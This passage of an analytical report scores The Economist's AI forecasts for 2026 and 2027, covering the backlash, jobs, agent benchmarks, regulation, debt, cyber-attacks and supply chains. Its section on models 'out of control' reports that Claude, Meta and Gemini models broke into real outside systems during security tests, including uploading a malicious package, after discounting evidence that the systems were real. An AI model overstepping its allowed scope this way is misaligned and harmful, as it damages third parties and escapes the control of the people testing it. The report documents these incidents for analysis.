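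Standage's remark that a crash would not make AI worthless was not tested in 2026, because there was no crash. Its logic is sound, as Morningstar explains. If AI were going to have no lasting effect on the economy, today's valuations would be a bubble. But a bubble would not prove that AI will have no lasting effect, since railways in the late 19th century and information technology in the dotcom boom both ruined investors and raised productivity in the long run.

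### Backlash, and fear for jobs

A backlash against AI had begun before 2026. In *Silicon Valley’s tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026*, Goldman (2025) wrote in December about Silicon Valley's frustration with a sceptical public. She also noted that Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, had ended AI-driven pricing tests that raised costs for some shoppers.

During 2026 opposition to data centres became familiar enough for *The Wall Street Journal* to run the headline "Can a Prettier Data Center Curb the Community Backlash?", which Faster, Please! lists. In November, after the midterm elections, the data company Palantir hired a former Democratic senator as it faced scrutiny in the new Congress. In a radio report on the hiring, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that technology companies would go to great lengths to improve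 their reputations. Ibrahim has an interest in describing the backlash as strong, and Palantir has critics for reasons other than AI, but the hiring suggests that the company expected attention from Congress.

These episodes are evidence of a backlash, though it did not stop the spending. They do not show how large the backlash was. Measuring that would require polls that asked the public the same question year after year, or a count of the data centres that local opponents had stopped.

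Standage's forecast that concern about jobs would deepen held up, although it was a safe one. In an April paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think-tank, collected warnings from well beyond the AI industry. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, called mass unemployment caused by AI "a potential crisis on the horizon". The economist Anton Korinek thought that labour might become "optional for the economy" if companies build AI as capable as humans across the board. Senator Bernie Sanders's office feared, in a report, that nearly 100m jobs could be lost in ten years. That report came out before the edition, however, so Standage could already see part of this alarm.

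Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the Indian technology company Infosys, wrote a guest article for the edition. In February 2026 he warned that resentment among office workers could wreck AI (Business Today, *'White-collar worker resentment could wreck AI'*, 2026). A warning from a technology executive is better evidence of deepening concern than another from a longstanding critic.

Standage predicted concern and made no claim about how many graduates would find work. Worry can spread through news reports while hiring holds steady, so a fall in graduate unemployment would not prove him wrong. Some of the forecasters in the Council's digest were bolder and expected hiring freezes to hit graduates and junior professionals hardest. A rise in graduate unemployment alone would not prove them right, since employers may hire fewer graduates because of tariffs or high interest rates, without AI playing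 any part. To test their forecast, a researcher would have to compare recent graduates in occupations where AI can do much of the work with older workers in those occupations and with graduates in other occupations.

### Capability and regulation

AI agents improved much faster in 2026 than one would expect from the argument over adoption. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and scores them by the share of projects on which evaluators judge their work at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, weeks before the edition came out, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

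That result still means failure on more than half the projects, and it took the company's most capable public model at a high-effort setting. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Even so, companies that had good reason to put off using agents in November 2025 had a very different product available a year later. The digest from the Council of the European Union, published in January, includes the view that "the hype around AI has already peaked", which was badly wrong about capability.

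AI also solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The journal *Nature* came closest to anticipating this. According to the Council's summary, *Nature* wrote in its outlook for 2026 that AI-powered research could lead to the first major breakthroughs made entirely by AI. The Riemann proof doesn't quite fit that description, because Alpöge guided the work.

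Standage's five sentences on AI treat it as a matter of investment and jobs. They do not mention what the technology would be able to do in 2026 or how governments would regulate it, though the edition's many other articles may have covered those subjects. His emphasis is still telling in a year when AI's abilities changed so much.

The main regulatory surprise came from the American government. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. An executive order the same month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system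 in practice.

According to the Council's digest, Vox had predicted that the federal government would propose no comprehensive AI safety regulation in 2026. This may be literally right, since a voluntary framework is not comprehensive regulation, but a reader who relied on it would have expected Washington to leave the companies alone. Standage came closest to predicting these events in his item on American politics, where he wrote that Trump's rule by "bullying, tariffs and executive orders" would go on.

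## The 2027 edition: a growing backlash and more cyber-attacks

Standage published his letter for 2027 online on 17 November 2026, two weeks after America's midterm elections. AI is fourth among his ten trends, according to *10 pronósticos para el mundo en 2027* (Cerdas, 2026), a summary for a Costa Rican news site. AI was seventh the year before. Standage expects the backlash against AI to grow, the danger of a market crash to rise, more capable models to set off a wave of cyber-attacks, and companies and governments to worry about political risks to AI supply chains. He also mentions AI in his introduction and in his items on bond markets and space.

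The Economist made a bolder claim when it presented the edition. Karpenko (2026), in *Кризисы и перезапуск Голливуда*, an article for a Russian state broadcaster, quotes it as saying that political and financial upheaval was likely and that upheaval caused by AI was practically inevitable. The prediction is too vague to score, because The Economist did not define upheaval and something in any recent year would qualify.

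As reported, none of Standage's AI forecasts comes with a probability, so readers can't calculate Brier scores for them and can only compare the end of 2027 with the end of 2026.

### Is the backlash based on imagined harms?

A growing backlash is a fairly safe forecast, because opposition to data centres and worry about jobs were already widespread in 2026. The midterms also gave the Democrats both houses of Congress, as Elia (2026) notes in *The Economist avanza las 10 tendencias de 2027*, so Trump's opponents can now hold hearings on AI.

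Standage's explanation of the backlash is more open to dispute. According to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *«شيء ما سينكسر».. «إيكونوميست» تستشرف 2027* (2026), he thinks the data do not support fears about lost jobs or about data centres' use of energy and water. On this view, people are rejecting AI more for its imagined effects than for its real ones. This claim is about the present, so it gets no verdict.

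The claim is strongest on water. Andy Masley, an independent writer on data centres, also says fears about water use are overblown in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk (*Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*, 2026). But the interview treats the climate harm from data centres' growing demand for electricity as real. National totals can also hide local problems, since a data centre that uses a tiny share of a country's electricity may still strain the grid of a nearby town.

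Much of the fear about jobs concerns AI's future effects, which data on past employment can't show. A freelancer who saw how quickly AI agents improved on the Remote Labor Index in 2026 can reasonably worry before any effect appears in the employment figures.

Standage's other forecasts also give people reasons to object to AI. If he is right, AI will bring more cyber-attacks, a greater risk of a crash and higher borrowing costs. Elia's summary links the stronger backlash to risks in cybersecurity, finance and the political use of AI.

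### Debt, and the danger of a crash

The 2027 letter attributes the danger of a crash to debt, whereas the leader a year earlier attributed it to disappointing adoption. Standage expects AI companies to borrow more, in complex and opaque deals.

Debt can spread losses beyond shareholders. Suppose a data centre that cost $10bn loses 30% of its value. If shareholders paid for all of it, they bear the whole $3bn loss. If they put in $2bn and borrowed the other $8bn, they lose their entire $2bn, and the lenders may lose $1bn because the data centre is now worth only $7bn. When the lenders are banks, insurers or pension funds, people who never bought a share in an AI company can suffer. Opaque deals make this worse, because lenders who can't tell which of them holds the losses may stop lending to one another.

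The forecast is that the *danger* will rise, so a year without a crash would not refute it. The interest that lenders charge is one way to measure danger. A company pays more than a safe government does to borrow for the same period, and the difference, called the spread, roughly follows the risk of default:

spread ≈ p × L

Here p is the yearly probability that the company defaults, and L is the share of lenders' money that would be lost if it did. If lenders expect to lose 60% in a default and charge a spread of three percentage points, p is about 5% a year. This somewhat overstates the true probability, because lenders also want a reward for taking the risk. Still, a widening spread would show that people with money at stake thought default was becoming more likely.

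Al Bayan reports that in his item on government debt, Standage blames the AI building boom for raising rich countries' borrowing costs, along with government overspending and inflation from higher energy prices. AI companies compete with governments for the same savings, which pushes up interest rates. For a country whose debt equals its annual output, each extra percentage point of interest costs 1% of output a year once the government has replaced its old bonds with new ones.

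It is easy to check whether borrowing costs rise in 2027, but very hard to tell how much of a rise comes from AI. Even a collapse in AI spending would not settle this, because frightened investors would probably move into government bonds and central banks might cut rates. Governments' borrowing costs could then fall for reasons that have little to do with competition for savings. The part of the forecast about AI is too vague to score, and so is Standage's conclusion that something, somewhere, has to give, because he does not name a country or an event.

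### More flaws, and more attacks?

The summaries differ on how large an increase in cyber-attacks Standage expects. Al Bayan describes a wave of attacks and Cerdas an avalanche, while *The Economist спрогнозировал главные события 2027 года* (2026), from the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, says only that more powerful models will intensify attacks. A small increase would fit Kommersant's summary but not the other two.

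Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share sounds reassuring, but if the number of flaws doubles, so does the number that attackers exploit:

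100,000 × 0.014 = 1,400

At the same share, the number for 2025 would have been half that or less.

These figures count flaws rather than attacks. Criminals can use one flaw against thousands of organisations, and they need no flaw if an employee gives away a password. The surge is partly good news, because software becomes safer when its maker finds and repairs a flaw. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and it credits language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026).

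However, flaws are being fixed more slowly than they are found. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 there that were marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). About 4% had therefore been fixed, though some of the reports were probably recent. Until the maintainers fix the remaining flaws, an attacker with a similar model may find them too.

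Developers can make this harder by restricting their best models. Anthropic offers the public Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards. Security organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. But such limits only delay attackers, because the best models that anyone can download are some months behind the leading ones, and a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. If the gap stays that short, attackers will have models nearly as good as today's best during 2027, so Standage's forecast is plausible.

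### Models "out of control"

In his introduction, Standage lists AI models getting out of control, along with self-driving taxis and humanoid robots, among the signs that life has come to resemble science fiction. He is describing the present rather than making a forecast, but he had evidence for the claim about AI models.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian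 Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe similar incidents at two other developers.

The models in these incidents were "out of control" in the sense that they did harm nobody intended, but Anthropic's four cases are not evidence that they were trying to escape human control. People made the configuration error, and the models were carrying out the kind of task they had been given. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which do not include a separate one that British government testers reported. However, it did not attribute everything to human error, and judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

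Counting such incidents in 2027 could mislead, because a new law may increase the number reported even if no more occur. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January and will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The kind of incident will be more informative than the count, especially whether a model enters an outside system in ordinary use or hides what it has done.

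### Supply chains and data centres in orbit

Political risks to AI supply chains were already evident in 2026. In June the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers lost access to them for almost three weeks. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft rules would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites and apps.

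Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has its own item in Standage's letter. He calls the next two years critical there, partly because Xi Jinping, China's leader, set 2027 as a deadline for his armed forces to be ready to take the island. With all this in the news, companies and governments are almost certain to worry about supply chains. Standage forecasts only that worry, as he did with graduates' jobs a year earlier, so he can be right even if no supply chain breaks.

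His remark on space commits him to even less. He expects SpaceX's Starship to begin launching satellites regularly, and thinks cheaper launches will prepare the way for data centres in orbit, an idea that may be less crazy than it sounds. Orbit offers plentiful sunlight for power and no neighbours to object. Cooling is harder, because there is no air or water to carry heat away and a data centre must radiate all of it into space. The power that a panel radiates from one side is

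P = εσAT⁴

where A is its area, T its temperature in kelvin, σ a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε a number between 0 and 1 for how well the surface radiates. At 27°C, or 300 kelvin, and with ε at 0.9, each square metre gets rid of about 413 watts per side. One megawatt of computing, which is tiny by the standards of AI data centres, would need about 1,200 square metres of panel radiating from both sides, even before counting heat from the Sun and the Earth. Rockets have to lift all of that, which is why the price of a launch matters so much. But "may be less crazy" is too vague to score. It would still be true if nobody put a data centre in orbit in 2027, or ever.

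### Tests for December 2027

Standage's four main AI forecasts are not yet due. The tests below are this report's own, and The Economist has not endorsed them. They include one for his remark about models out of control, because readers may want to know whether it looks better or worse after a year. A result between the last two columns would mean a forecast partly held up.

| Claim | Measure | Result in favour | Result against |
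|---|---|---|---|
| The backlash grows | Share of Americans who tell the pollster Pew that they are more concerned than excited about AI | Up by at least five points on the last poll before the letter | The same or lower |
| The danger of a crash rises | Average spread on AI companies' bonds | At least one percentage point wider than on 17 November 2026 | The same or narrower |
| A wave of cyber-attacks | Newly recorded flaws that attackers exploit, on VulnCheck's figures from January to mid-November | 2,800 or more | 1,400 or fewer |
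| Worry about supply chains | Number of S&P 500 companies that raise political risks to AI chips or models when presenting third-quarter results | At least 50% more than in 2026 | The same or fewer |
| Models out of control | Incidents that a developer or government confirms | A model enters an outside system in ordinary use, or hides having done so | No unauthorised entry of any kind |

The threshold for cyber-attacks is high because the number of exploited flaws apparently doubled in 2026. Another doubling would justify the word "wave", though investigators would still have to show that attackers were using AI. The test for a crash could also go wrong, because spreads widen when investors become nervous about something else, such as a war. A reader can allow for this by checking whether spreads for AI companies widened more than those for other companies with similar credit ratings.
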